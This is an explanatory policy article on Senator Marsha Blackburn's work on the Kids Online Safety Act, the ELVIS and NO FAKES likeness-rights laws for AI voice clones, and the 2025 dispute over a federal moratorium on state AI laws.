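# Marsha Blackburn on AI regulation, likeness rights and children's online safety

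## Blackburn's record and the Kids Online Safety Act

Marsha Blackburn is a Republican senator from Tennessee. She served in the House of Representatives from 2003 to 2019, entered the Senate in January 2019 and won a second term in 2024. She won the state's governorship in November 2026, according to Knox in *Marsha Blackburn wins Tennessee gubernatorial race* (2026).

She has had a say over technology law for most of that time through her committee seats. In the House she sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which writes telecommunications and internet bills, and she chaired its communications and technology subcommittee in 2017 and 2018. In the Senate she sits on the Commerce Committee, where bills on online consumer protection start, and on the Judiciary Committee, which handles copyright. Members of these committees have argued for years over Section 230, the 1996 law that shields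 online services from most liability for what their users post.

Nashville is the centre of country music recording and publishing, and its songwriters, performers and labels are an organised constituency with a direct interest in who may copy a voice. Blackburn knew the business before she reached Congress, having run Tennessee's film, entertainment and music commission in the mid-1990s.

Blackburn sums up the people she wants technology law to protect as "kids, creators and conservatives". She used the phrase in 2025 while opposing a federal block on state AI laws, and said Congress should first pass national protections such as the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), according to *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That dispute was about preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on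 the same subject. Blackburn wrote KOSA with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal before the dispute began. The bill passed the Senate in 2024 but has never become law.

### What the bill requires

Blackburn introduced the current version of the *Kids Online Safety Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in May 2025. It applies to online video games, messaging applications, video streaming services, and social media and other sites built mainly around user posts, if people under 17 use them or are reasonably likely to. It exempts email, broadband, ordinary text messaging, nonprofits, schools, libraries, news sites and business software.

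At its centre is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. A platform must "exercise reasonable care in the creation and implementation of any design feature" so as to prevent or reduce the harms on a fixed list:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- clinically diagnosable depression and anxiety, where they relate to compulsive use
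- patterns of compulsive use
- severe physical violence or online harassment
- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis or alcohol, and gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

The duty applies only if a reasonable person would agree that the platform could have foreseen the harm and that the design feature contributes to it.

Autoplay, for example, is one of the design features the bill names, along with infinite scrolling, push notifications, in-game purchases and appearance-altering filters. The bill defines compulsive usage as persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major life activity, and it lists sleep as one such activity. If a video service with many 15-year-old users could foresee that autoplay at two in the morning would keep them awake, it would have to take reasonable steps to address the problem. The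 bill doesn't specify which steps, so the service might stop autoplay at night, cap the number of videos in a row, or drop the feature for minors.

When a service knows that a user is a minor, it must also limit autoplay by default, set its other safeguards to the most protective level it offers, and avoid menus that nudge the user into switching the protections off. "Knows" covers both actual knowledge and knowledge that the circumstances fairly imply. The duty of care does not depend on this knowledge, since it concerns harm to minors in general.

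The remaining safeguards let minors restrict who can contact them, hide their personal data, limit location sharing, and switch from personalised recommendations to a chronological feed. Parents get tools to see a minor's settings, restrict purchases, and view and limit time spent on the service. For children under 13, parents can also change the settings, and the parental tools are on by default. Platforms must respond to reports of harm within 10 days, or 21 days if they have fewer than 10 million monthly users in the United States. They may not show ads for drugs, tobacco, gambling or alcohol to users they know are minors.

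The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general would enforce the bill. In February 2024, the sponsors made a change that matters to the argument over censorship: only the FTC would enforce the duty of care, while states could sue over the more specific rules.

### Passage in the Senate, failure in the House

Blackburn and Blumenthal first introduced KOSA in February 2022, after the Wall Street Journal's reporting on Facebook's internal research and five subcommittee hearings that the two senators led, as her office recounts in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage* (2026). The Senate passed the bill 91–3 on 30 July 2024, in a package with a children's privacy bill. Republicans Rand Paul and Mike Lee and Democrat Ron Wyden voted against it.

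The House never voted on the bill. By December the package had "languished in the House for months", according to *Senators Ramp up Pressure on House to Pass Online Safety, Privacy Package* (2024), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. The sponsors tried to win over Republican leaders by negotiating new free-speech language with the social network X, which led its owner, Elon Musk, to endorse the bill, CT Mirror (2024) reported. The changes did not persuade them, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that month that lawmakers had to be sure a duty of care would not allow violations of free speech, according to The Record's *Kids' online safety bill faces dim prospects of passage this session*. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

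The bill kept gaining co-sponsors in the Senate. Blackburn counted 69 in a December 2025 floor speech for the bill, which her office published as *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025), and 75 by the following summer. Her argument had hardly changed since 2022. She said that the companies know what their products do to children and keep the designs because those designs are profitable.

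### Would platforms remove lawful speech?

The free-speech objection to KOSA is that platforms would remove borderline posts when they cannot tell where their liability begins. If the FTC can punish a platform for contributing to eating disorders, the platform risks more by recommending such a post than by removing it, so it would remove advice on healthy eating along with posts that glorify starvation. Opponents quoted in The Record expect the same to happen to educational material about being gay. This could happen without any official ordering or wanting it. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told the outlet that KOSA would let the government "create incentives for censorship". David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute called the bill "a dangerous assault on free speech", as Liu reported in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at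 Protecting Children Online* (2026).

LGBTQ advocates worried more specifically that KOSA would be used against their community, and Blackburn's own remarks added to that worry. In a video released in 2023 by the Family Policy Alliance, a conservative Christian group, she named "protecting minor children from the transgender in this culture" among conservatives' priorities. She then brought up KOSA and described social media as a place where children are indoctrinated. Her staff replied that she had been talking about two separate subjects and that the bill would not target any community, but opponents could now cite remarks in which one of the bill's two authors appeared to describe the use they feared.

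The sponsors have changed the text substantially in response. The 2022 version required platforms to act in a minor's best interests, a much looser standard than reasonable care in design. The 2025 text lets minors search freely and reach information about preventing the listed harms. It also ties depression and anxiety to clinical symptoms and compulsive use, and bars any government body from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' viewpoints. Some LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition after an earlier revision, while others did not, according to CT Mirror (2026). Blumenthal responds to the remaining critics that the bill is "content neutral", that it regulates product design, and that neither the FTC nor the states could sue over speech. Blackburn opened one floor speech by listing things she said KOSA does not do, including covering news outlets and giving the government new authority,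 as Feiner noted in *Congress moves forward on kids online safety*. The claim about authority is hard to reconcile with the bill, which creates a new duty for the FTC to enforce.

These changes almost completely answer the objection for autoplay and late-night notifications, which a platform can switch off without looking at what anyone has posted. They work less well for recommendation systems, which count as design features but also choose content. The viewpoint clause restrains the government, but a cautious company could still stop recommending a whole subject to teenagers, and the right to search is little help to a teenager who does not know what to search for. The link to compulsive use applies to depression and anxiety but not to eating disorders or suicidal behaviour, where the line between harmful and helpful posts is hardest to draw. One clause even preserves platforms' freedom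 to block "harmful material to minors as described in section 102(a)", the section that contains the duty of care, and this wording fits poorly with the claim that the section is only about design.

Letting only the FTC enforce the duty answered the fear that a hostile state attorney general would use it against LGBTQ content. But in August 2026 Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, warned that the bill could still be "weaponized" against LGBTQ young people. He said in *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA* (2026) that his concerns had grown because the FTC under Trump was itself targeting transgender children.

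Privacy groups also raise concerns about age checks. KOSA and the rival House bill both contain a disclaimer that they do not require them. But some operators might still verify ages to make sure they comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026), a comparison of the two bills by Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

### The House's version without a duty of care

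On 29 June 2026 the House passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117, as Roll Call reported in *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). It includes a section modelled on KOSA, without the duty of care. The main differences, as the Congressional Research Service describes them, are these:

| | KOSA, as amended in August 2026 | KIDS Act, online safety section |
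|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in the design of features | Reasonable policies, practices and procedures |
| Harms | The House's list, plus eating disorders, substance use disorders, suicidal behaviour, depression, anxiety and compulsive use | Severe threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling, deceptive financial practices |
| Services | Social media, games, messaging, video streaming | Platforms whose primary purpose is sharing user posts |
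| Knowledge that a user is a minor | Actual, or fairly implied by circumstances | Knew or should have known |
| Direct messaging | No explicit rules | Controls for parents and teenagers |

The gap is narrower than the sponsors' language suggests. Under the House bill, a social media company would still have to let minors limit features that encourage compulsive use, which could well include autoplay. The company would not have to consider whether autoplay was contributing to a user's depression, or redesign the feature if it was. The House bill might not cover streaming services.

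Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, defended the package as a "workable compromise", according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). Supporters of the House version say a duty of care invites First Amendment challenges. An industry source quoted in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) said companies know how to operate under a "reasonable" standard, while a duty of care is less tested. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed to the bill's preemption terms, which he and Guthrie had rewritten so that federal law would set a minimum. He told the House that states could still pass stronger laws, "including those with a duty of care".

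Free-speech groups still objected to the House bill after it dropped the duty. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the bill would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet", Roll Call reported. The trade group NetChoice preferred the House text but thought it would fail the same constitutional test. These objections weaken the House's case somewhat, because the compromise gave up the strongest part of KOSA but kept much of the legal risk.

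Blackburn made the duty of care a condition of her support. She argued that without it companies would keep putting profit ahead of children's safety, and that the country needed a federal standard that covered product design. On the night of the vote, she and Blumenthal said the House had left in place a status quo in which "Big Tech uses our kids as profit centers" (Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). Pallone's point about the states answers only part of this objection, because a state with a duty of care could enforce it, but children in other states would have the weaker federal rules.

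Blackburn's ally Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further, saying the House bill would help social media companies get lawsuits against them thrown out. The bill's text gives limited support for that claim. The Congressional Research Service found that the bill leaves state contract, tort and product liability law in place, although a company could cite its compliance with a federal standard as evidence that it had behaved reasonably.

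### The committee vote and AI chatbots

The Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA, with a substitute text from Blackburn, by unanimous voice vote on 5 August 2026. She called the House's text "toothless" and told colleagues that senators would not agree to it, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026).

By then she had extended to AI her argument that a company had written down what its product would do to minors and released it anyway. In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages. Blackburn supported a congressional investigation and said the report reaffirmed the need to pass KOSA.

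KOSA only partly covers that case. A chatbot inside Instagram is a component of a covered platform, and if it keeps teenagers on the app longer, it meets the bill's definition of a design feature. A stand-alone chatbot is not a forum for user posts, a game or a streaming service, and it would be hard to classify as a messaging application under the 2025 text.

The committee approved three other bills the same day that deal directly with AI products, none of them Blackburn's. The CHATBOT Act, from the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, and several colleagues, would require a parent's consent for a teenager to open an account and would let parents oversee their children's chatbot use through family accounts. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, companies would have to make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing minors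 obscene material or encouraging suicidal thoughts, refer suicidal users to crisis services and, where there is a family account, alert the parents. Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban chatbot advertising to minors and limit a chatbot's memory of a minor's conversations to 30 days unless a parent agreed to more. Liu found that Cruz resisted the memory limit, arguing that longer memory helps with tasks such as learning a language. The third bill, on AI toys, would commission a study and a joint plan from two federal agencies.

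The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, opposed KOSA and both chatbot bills. It argued that the bills would replace parents' judgement with "prescriptive federal mandates" based on vague standards, Broadband Breakfast reported.

KOSA then needed time on the Senate floor. The quickest route is unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects, but the three senators who voted against KOSA in 2024 were all still in office and any of them could object. Otherwise, the majority leader, John Thune, would have to fit a full debate and roll call in among spending bills and an election. Josh Withrow of the R Street Institute, a think tank, opposes the duty of care and told The Record that Thune might not call a vote at all. Josh Golin, who directs the child advocacy group Fairplay, was more hopeful because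 the two chambers had already settled their differences over preemption and moved closer on what a platform must know about a user's age. Blackburn was also trying to pass KOSA as part of her federal AI bill. There was no sign of a Senate floor vote by early December 2026, about a month before the bill would lapse again.

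## Rights over voice and likeness: the ELVIS Act and the NO FAKES Act

The laws Blackburn backs for performers create a likeness right, which is a person's legal right to control the use of their voice, image or name. That person can sue to enforce it, whereas KOSA would rely mainly on regulators. Tennessee has had such a law since 1984 and extended it to cover AI imitations in 2024 through the ELVIS Act. Blackburn has been trying since 2023 to pass a federal version, the NO FAKES Act.

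### Tennessee's ELVIS Act

Tennessee's Personal Rights Protection Act of 1984 followed years of litigation over who could sell Elvis Presley's image after his death in 1977. It gave every person a property right in their name, photograph and likeness, which their heirs could inherit. In practice it applied to advertising and merchandise. A company could not, for example, put a singer's face on a billboard without permission. The act did not cover voices, so a singer could not sue under it over a convincing vocal imitation, even in a commercial.

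The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act closed that gap by adding voice to the list and defining it to include a simulation as well as the person's actual voice. The Act also goes beyond advertising. Anyone who publishes or performs a person's voice or likeness, knowing that the person did not authorise it, is now liable. So is anyone who distributes software or another tool whose primary purpose is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. That clause would cover a website that offers only one star's cloned voice, but probably not a general music generator, even if some users made it imitate the star.

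The exceptions cover news and sports coverage, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody, portrayals of a real person in a film, and fleeting uses, to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A film loses the exception if its makers intend to pass it off as an authentic recording and succeed. Victims can seek an injunction, their actual losses and the violator's profits. A record label can sue on behalf of an artist under exclusive contract. Unauthorised use can also be a misdemeanour.

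The state legislature passed the act without a dissenting vote, and Governor Bill Lee signed it in March 2024. As a US senator, Blackburn had no part in the vote. She has since defended the act. At a May 2025 Senate hearing, she cited it as a reason to oppose a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to a Tech Policy Press transcript.

A state law like the ELVIS Act may not be enforceable against the platforms where cloned songs spread. Section 230 does not protect websites from intellectual property claims, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers claims under state law or only those under federal law. A Tennessee singer who sued a video site under the ELVIS Act could lose solely because the court limited the exception to federal claims.

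### The federal right

The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* would remove that doubt with a provision that treats it as an intellectual property law for the purposes of Section 230. The version that the Judiciary Committee approved would give every individual, famous or not, the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or appearance. A digital replica is a "newly created, computer-generated, highly realistic" representation that is readily identifiable as a particular person, in a work where that person did not perform or where their performance was fundamentally altered. The definition excludes impressions by human performers, as well as sampling and remixing done with the copyright holder's permission.

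People cannot sell the right during their lifetime, and creditors cannot take it in a bankruptcy. They can license it, on these terms:

- An adult's licence lasts at most 10 years. It must be in writing, carry a signature and describe the intended uses with reasonable specificity.
- A minor's licence lasts at most five years, ends at 18 and needs a court's approval.
- A union agreement that deals with digital replicas can replace these limits.

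The right passes to heirs for 10 years after death. They can renew it for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, if they show that the person's voice or likeness has been in active, authorised public use. Under the committee's text, this requirement is easy for a recording star's estate to meet, since having an old album on sale counts as active use. The text also lets the estates of people who died long ago register, so Presley's could hold the federal right until 2047.

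Under the bill, anyone who makes an unauthorised replica available to the public is liable if they know it is unauthorised or deliberately avoid finding out. The text does not cover a replica that someone makes and keeps private, although Donaldson (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the bill as also covering those who produce replicas. As in Tennessee, makers of tools are liable only for products they design or market mainly for imitating specific people without permission. The maker of a general-purpose generator is therefore not liable when a user misuses it, which helps explain why OpenAI could endorse the bill.

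Platforms get a notice and takedown system, which spares them liability if they promptly remove material after a valid complaint. They have no general duty to look for replicas. If they do lose a case, the damages depend heavily on whether they tried to follow the rules:

| Who is liable | Fixed damages |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A platform that made a good-faith effort to comply | $25,000 per work |
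| A platform that did not | $5,000 per display, copy, transmission or instance of availability, up to $750,000 per work |
| Any other company or organisation | $25,000 per work |

A plaintiff can claim actual losses plus the violator's profits instead, if those come to more. Courts can add punitive damages for wilful violations.

### A cloned song, step by step

Suppose a fan clones a Nashville singer's voice, uses it to make a new song, and uploads the song to a video site labelled "made with AI". The song is a digital replica because the singer never recorded it and listeners recognise the voice. The label does not protect the fan, because the bill rules out disclaimers as a defence.

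The singer or the singer's record company sends the site a notice with an electronic signature, a link to the song, and a statement of good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised and that none of the exceptions applies. The site must remove the song as soon as is technologically and practically feasible and tell both the sender and the uploader. It must also remove later uploads of the same file, which it identifies by a digital fingerprint, a code unique to that file. A version at a slightly different pitch might not match, and the singer would then have to send another notice.

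The fan thinks the ballad is a parody of the singer's sentimental style and files a counter-notice, which takes much more effort. The fan must sign it on paper in front of a notary, explain under penalty of perjury why the parody exception applies, give an address and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site can then leave the song down or restore it. To restore it, the site must send the singer a copy of the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days, and it can't restore the song if the singer sues in the meantime.

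The fan owes nothing if the judge agrees that the song is a parody. Otherwise, the fan must pay the singer's legal fees and the greater of $5,000 or the singer's actual losses plus the fan's profits. A fan who wins recovers legal fees only if the singer sued in bad faith.

The site owes nothing if it followed the procedure. A site that received the notice, left the song up and had made no real effort to comply owes $5,000 every time it plays the song for someone, up to $750,000 per work. A popular song could reach that cap, which takes 150 plays, within minutes, and a second cloned song could cost the site another $750,000.

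### Would the ELVIS Act survive?

The ELVIS Act would almost certainly survive the NO FAKES Act. The federal bill would override state claims over digital replicas in expressive works such as songs and films, but it exempts any state statute or common law on digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, and the ELVIS Act took effect six months before that date. A separate exception preserves existing state liability for tools that can produce replicas, so Tennessee's clause on imitation software would also survive. A Tennessee singer could choose between the state law, which allows criminal charges, and the federal one, which provides a takedown system and fixed damages.

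States that had not acted by that date would lose much of their freedom to do so. They could still legislate on sexually explicit or election-related replicas, but a new state law giving singers stronger rights over cloned songs would have no effect. Tennessee would face the same limit if it later added new claims to the ELVIS Act. Blackburn's office lists the override of future state laws among the bill's main features. The bill would protect her own state's law while restricting states that act later, which is in tension with her defence of state AI laws in 2025.

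### From a 2023 draft to the Senate floor

In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated imitations of Drake and The Weeknd. It drew hundreds of thousands of listens before streaming services removed it. Blackburn's office still uses it as the leading example of the problem, alongside the case of a Baltimore school athletic director who faked a recording of his principal making racist remarks. In October 2023, Blackburn, fellow Republican Thom Tillis and the Democrats Chris Coons and Amy Klobuchar published a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act for comment. They introduced the bill in 2024 and again in April 2025. In *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*, the law firm Manatt counts the 2026 version as the proposal's fourth appearance.

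At the May 2025 hearing, the country singer Martina McBride urged senators to pass the NO FAKES Act. In testimony published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office (2025), McBride said the bill would let people have a harmful deepfake removed without going to court, and that it "doesn't stand in the way of protected uses like news, parodies, or criticism". The bill also permits uses of AI that the singer consents to. Blackburn brought up Randy Travis, a country star who lost most of his speech to a stroke and used AI to sing on a new record.

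The sponsors introduced a revised bill on 20 May 2026. It added the counter-notice procedure, exempted libraries, archives and research institutions, and adjusted the rules for music streaming services, according to *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. The bill has an unusually broad range of endorsers for technology legislation, including the three major record companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the AFL-CIO, Disney, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI. The Nashville songwriters' association said the bill "emulates the ELVIS ACT". Spotify was less enthusiastic, saying there was still work to do.

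The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by unanimous voice vote on 18 June 2026. By then it had 16 Senate sponsors, eight from each party. Despite the vote, Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns, and Democrat Alex Padilla raised concerns about the burden on platforms, according to *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* by the consultancy Cogent Strategies. Cruz asked in particular whether the text protected AI parody well enough, Complete Music Update (2026) reported.

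On 30 September Blackburn asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. Cruz, who had not changed his mind, objected, which was enough to block it. He said the bill was not ready, and asked whether it could apply to satire from The Onion or the AI-generated images that Trump posts, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), which drew on Politico's reporting. Blackburn replied that the bill did not threaten free speech and was aimed at online scams that would be plainly illegal offline. Coons called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Cruz said he was happy to work with Blackburn but objected "at least as of now".

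The quarrel between Cruz and Blackburn was only partly about this bill. They had been on opposite sides of the moratorium fight, and she also wanted NO FAKES in a larger AI package that he thought could not pass the Senate. His question about satire should still be answered from the bill's text.

### Satire and the takedown rules

The Onion would probably win a lawsuit brought under the NO FAKES Act, because the bill exempts replicas in satire, parody, commentary, criticism, news reports and documentaries unless they are sexually explicit. Many images that politicians share are also too cartoonish to count as "highly realistic". The difficult case is a realistic video that shows a rival saying things they never said, with no sign that it is a joke. The exemption covers only "bona fide" satire and only uses "consistent with the public interest". A judge would have to decide what those terms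 mean, and they are vague for a law that regulates speech.

Most disputes would never reach a judge, though, and on those the critics have a better case. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression shares Cruz's concern about satire and expects platforms to remove lawful material to be safe. In *Tell Congress* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the bill would add another layer of censorship to existing takedown systems.

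The damages rules support them. A platform that reasonably but wrongly believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages. A platform that reasonably believes a video is a parody gets no such protection, because a realistic parody is still a digital replica and the exception only makes its use lawful. If the platform misjudges the exception and leaves the video up after a notice, it owes at least $25,000, while the bill sets no penalty for taking down a lawful parody. Few companies would therefore risk leaving one up.

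Blackburn's office presents the counter-notice as the safeguard for free speech. It is an improvement, but weaker than the one in copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a platform seeking protection from the uploader's claims must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days of a counter-notice, unless the complainant sues. NO FAKES sets a minimum wait but no deadline, and makes restoration optional. It also requires a notary. An anonymous satirist would have to reveal an address to the person they had mocked, who could ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify them even without a counter-notice.

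The sponsors' stronger answer is the penalty for false notices. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents a parody as unlawful owes at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. This should deter companies from sending thousands of automated complaints, although the injured uploader has to go to court to collect. The same penalty applies to false counter-notices, so the fan with the dog ballad would risk $5,000 for uploading the song and $25,000 for filing a counter-notice without considering in good faith whether it was a parody.

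EFF goes too far when it says the bill creates a property right in a person's "general style". The definition requires an identifiable voice or appearance, so an AI song that borrows a singer's phrasing and favourite subjects but uses a different voice would not be covered. EFF has a better case when it argues, as Complete Music Update reported, that the limits on licences are too weak to protect a performer who signs rights over to a studio or label. A new artist with little bargaining power could sign away exclusive use of a cloned voice for 10 years, and the label could keep using recordings made under the licence after that.

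Blackburn's point about scams is also truer of some scams than others. The bill would help a singer remove a fake advertisement in which their cloned voice sells a miracle cure, but it would do little about a caller who imitates a grandchild in distress. It covers replicas made available to the public, and a private phone call probably does not qualify.

Cruz has accepted fast takedowns himself. His TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's notice, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Applauds Presidential Signing of the TAKE IT DOWN Act*. That law has no counter-notice procedure. The comparison only partly undercuts his objection, because satire and commentary often imitate public figures but rarely use intimate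 images. Two amendments would largely meet his concern: protecting platforms that reasonably believe an exception applies, and requiring them to restore material by a fixed date if the complainant does not sue.

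## The 2025 fight over a federal moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws, including those already passed. Blackburn opposed it for more than a month, agreed to a shorter one on 29 June, and abandoned the agreement the next day.

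### From a ban to a condition on broadband money

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025) would have barred state and local governments from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The last term covered any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. A state could not have enforced a law on tenant-screening scores, for example.

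The moratorium would still have let states enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy, and general laws that treated AI like other technology doing the same job. Utah, for example, could have sued a chatbot company under the fraud statute it would use against a call centre, but could not have enforced its law requiring businesses to disclose that a customer is dealing with generative AI.

The House's version had little chance in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes there, and Republicans held 53 seats. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are not mainly about the budget, and a ban on enforcing state laws neither raises nor spends money. So Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chairman, turned the ban into a condition for federal funding (The Texas Tribune, 2025). His version, released on 5 June, put $500 million for AI infrastructure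 into the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Only states that paused their AI laws could have the money (Roll Call, 2025). Later that month the committee renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell disagreed by about $40 billion over what a state would lose by keeping its laws. Cruz said the condition applied only to the new $500 million, which comes to $10 million per state if divided equally. Cantwell, in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, argued that it reached the programme's entire $42.45 billion. She used Utah to show how:

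1. Federal officials had assigned Utah $317 million, but the state had not yet committed it to the companies that would build the networks.
2. The text stopped every state from committing its money until it certified that it would pause its AI laws, even if it wanted none of the new $500 million.
3. If Utah refused, the Commerce Department could take back the $317 million and offer it again with the pause attached.
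4. If Utah refused again, the money could go only to states that had agreed to the pause.

The Senate parliamentarian approved the provision after the committee specified that it would not put all $42 billion at stake, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. This supports Cruz's account of his intent, but the parliamentarian advises on Senate procedure, and the administration could still have read the text as Cantwell did. Axios (2025) reported that Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that opposed the pause, shared Cantwell's reading.

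### Blackburn's objection

At the May hearing where she defended the ELVIS Act, Blackburn said that until Congress had passed a preemptive law, "we can't call for a moratorium on those things", according to Tech Policy Press. Appearing with Cantwell in June, she said the ELVIS Act was very similar to the first NO FAKES Act, according to remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee. The comparison helped her case because Tennessee had enacted a protection that Congress had considered and failed to pass, and the moratorium threatened to suspend it with no federal law to replace it.

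Her argument allows for preemption once Congress has acted. She even proposed a two-year pause as an alternative to Cruz's ten-year one. That proposal is hard to reconcile with her principle, because a two-year pause without exemptions would also have suspended state laws before Congress had replaced them.

Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected on broader grounds, writing to Congress to defend states' authority. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said the moratorium would stop her state from enforcing new protections against AI-generated child pornography. In the Senate, Josh Hawley signed Blackburn's letter to the majority leader, John Thune, opposing the provision. Rand Paul and Ron Johnson also opposed it.

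### Cruz's case for a pause

Cruz first argued that complying with many different state laws would be costly. A developer usually releases one model nationwide, so if states set different rules for testing it or disclosing its use, the developer has to satisfy all of them or withhold the product from some states. Large companies can afford the lawyers for this more easily than small ones. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the cost of following many state regimes "a complete barrier to entry". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Cruz at a May hearing that he could hardly imagine how the company would comply with 50 sets of rules.

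In an interview with the Daily Caller News Foundation (2025), Cruz credited the light regulation of the internet under President Clinton with putting American companies ahead of European ones. He thought heavy state regulation would hand the AI industry to China. His examples were a California bill that he said would have crippled American AI, and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which he said "turns AI into the left's DEI police". In the committee's collection of statements, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued more modestly that Congress needed time to write consistent, evidence-based rules, and that a temporary pause gave it the best chance to do so.

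The argument is strongest for rules on how companies build and test models, because one large state can in effect set the rules for everyone. It is weaker for a law like the ELVIS Act, which forbids conduct that few legitimate companies engage in. The patchwork of state laws was also smaller than its critics suggested. Reason counted nearly 100 state laws in force and nearly 1,000 more proposals pending, while the R Street Institute, whose fellow Adam Thierer first proposed the moratorium in 2024, described "over 1,000 AI-related laws". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed the bill that Cruz cited.

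If a state risked only its share of $500 million, as Cruz said, California could have given up that money and kept regulating, and companies would still have faced different rules in the largest state. The moratorium could have ended the patchwork of state laws only if states stood to lose so much money that they could not refuse the pause, which was Cantwell's complaint.

Supporters expected Congress to use the moratorium to write a national standard, but Blackburn pointed out that it had failed to pass KOSA, the NO FAKES Act or a general privacy law. A pause would also have reduced the pressure on AI companies to accept a federal law, because they would already have had relief from state laws.

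### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Blackburn and Cruz announced a compromise on Sunday 29 June. She said she was pleased that Cruz had agreed to exempt laws that "protect kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals", according to PYMNTS. The main versions compare as follows:

| | House text, May | Cruz's Senate text, June | Compromise, 29 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 years | 10 years | 5 years |
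| Consequence for states | A direct ban on enforcing AI laws | No share of the $500 million if they enforce AI laws; all broadband money at risk, in Cantwell's reading | The same dispute over money |
| General laws | Exempt if they treat AI like comparable technology | Exempt | Exempt if they place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |
| Children's safety and likeness laws | No specific carve-out | Safe if technology-neutral, according to Cruz's committee | Named as exempt, subject to the same burden condition |

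The carve-outs also included laws on child sexual abuse material and on unfair or deceptive practices. The dispute that followed was about the burden condition, for reasons the ELVIS Act illustrates.

The compromise listed likeness laws as exempt, but the list ended with a condition that exempt laws not burden AI disproportionately. If Tennessee had prosecuted the operator of a website that sells clones of one singer's voice, the operator could have argued that the ELVIS Act failed this condition because nearly everyone it burdens is an AI company. Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, thought this argument would probably succeed. In their view, the comma before the condition strongly suggested that it governed the whole list, not just the last item, common law made by judges, as Tennessee might have argued. They also expected companies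 to be able to sue to stop a state from enforcing its law, so Tennessee would have faced litigation even if it eventually won.

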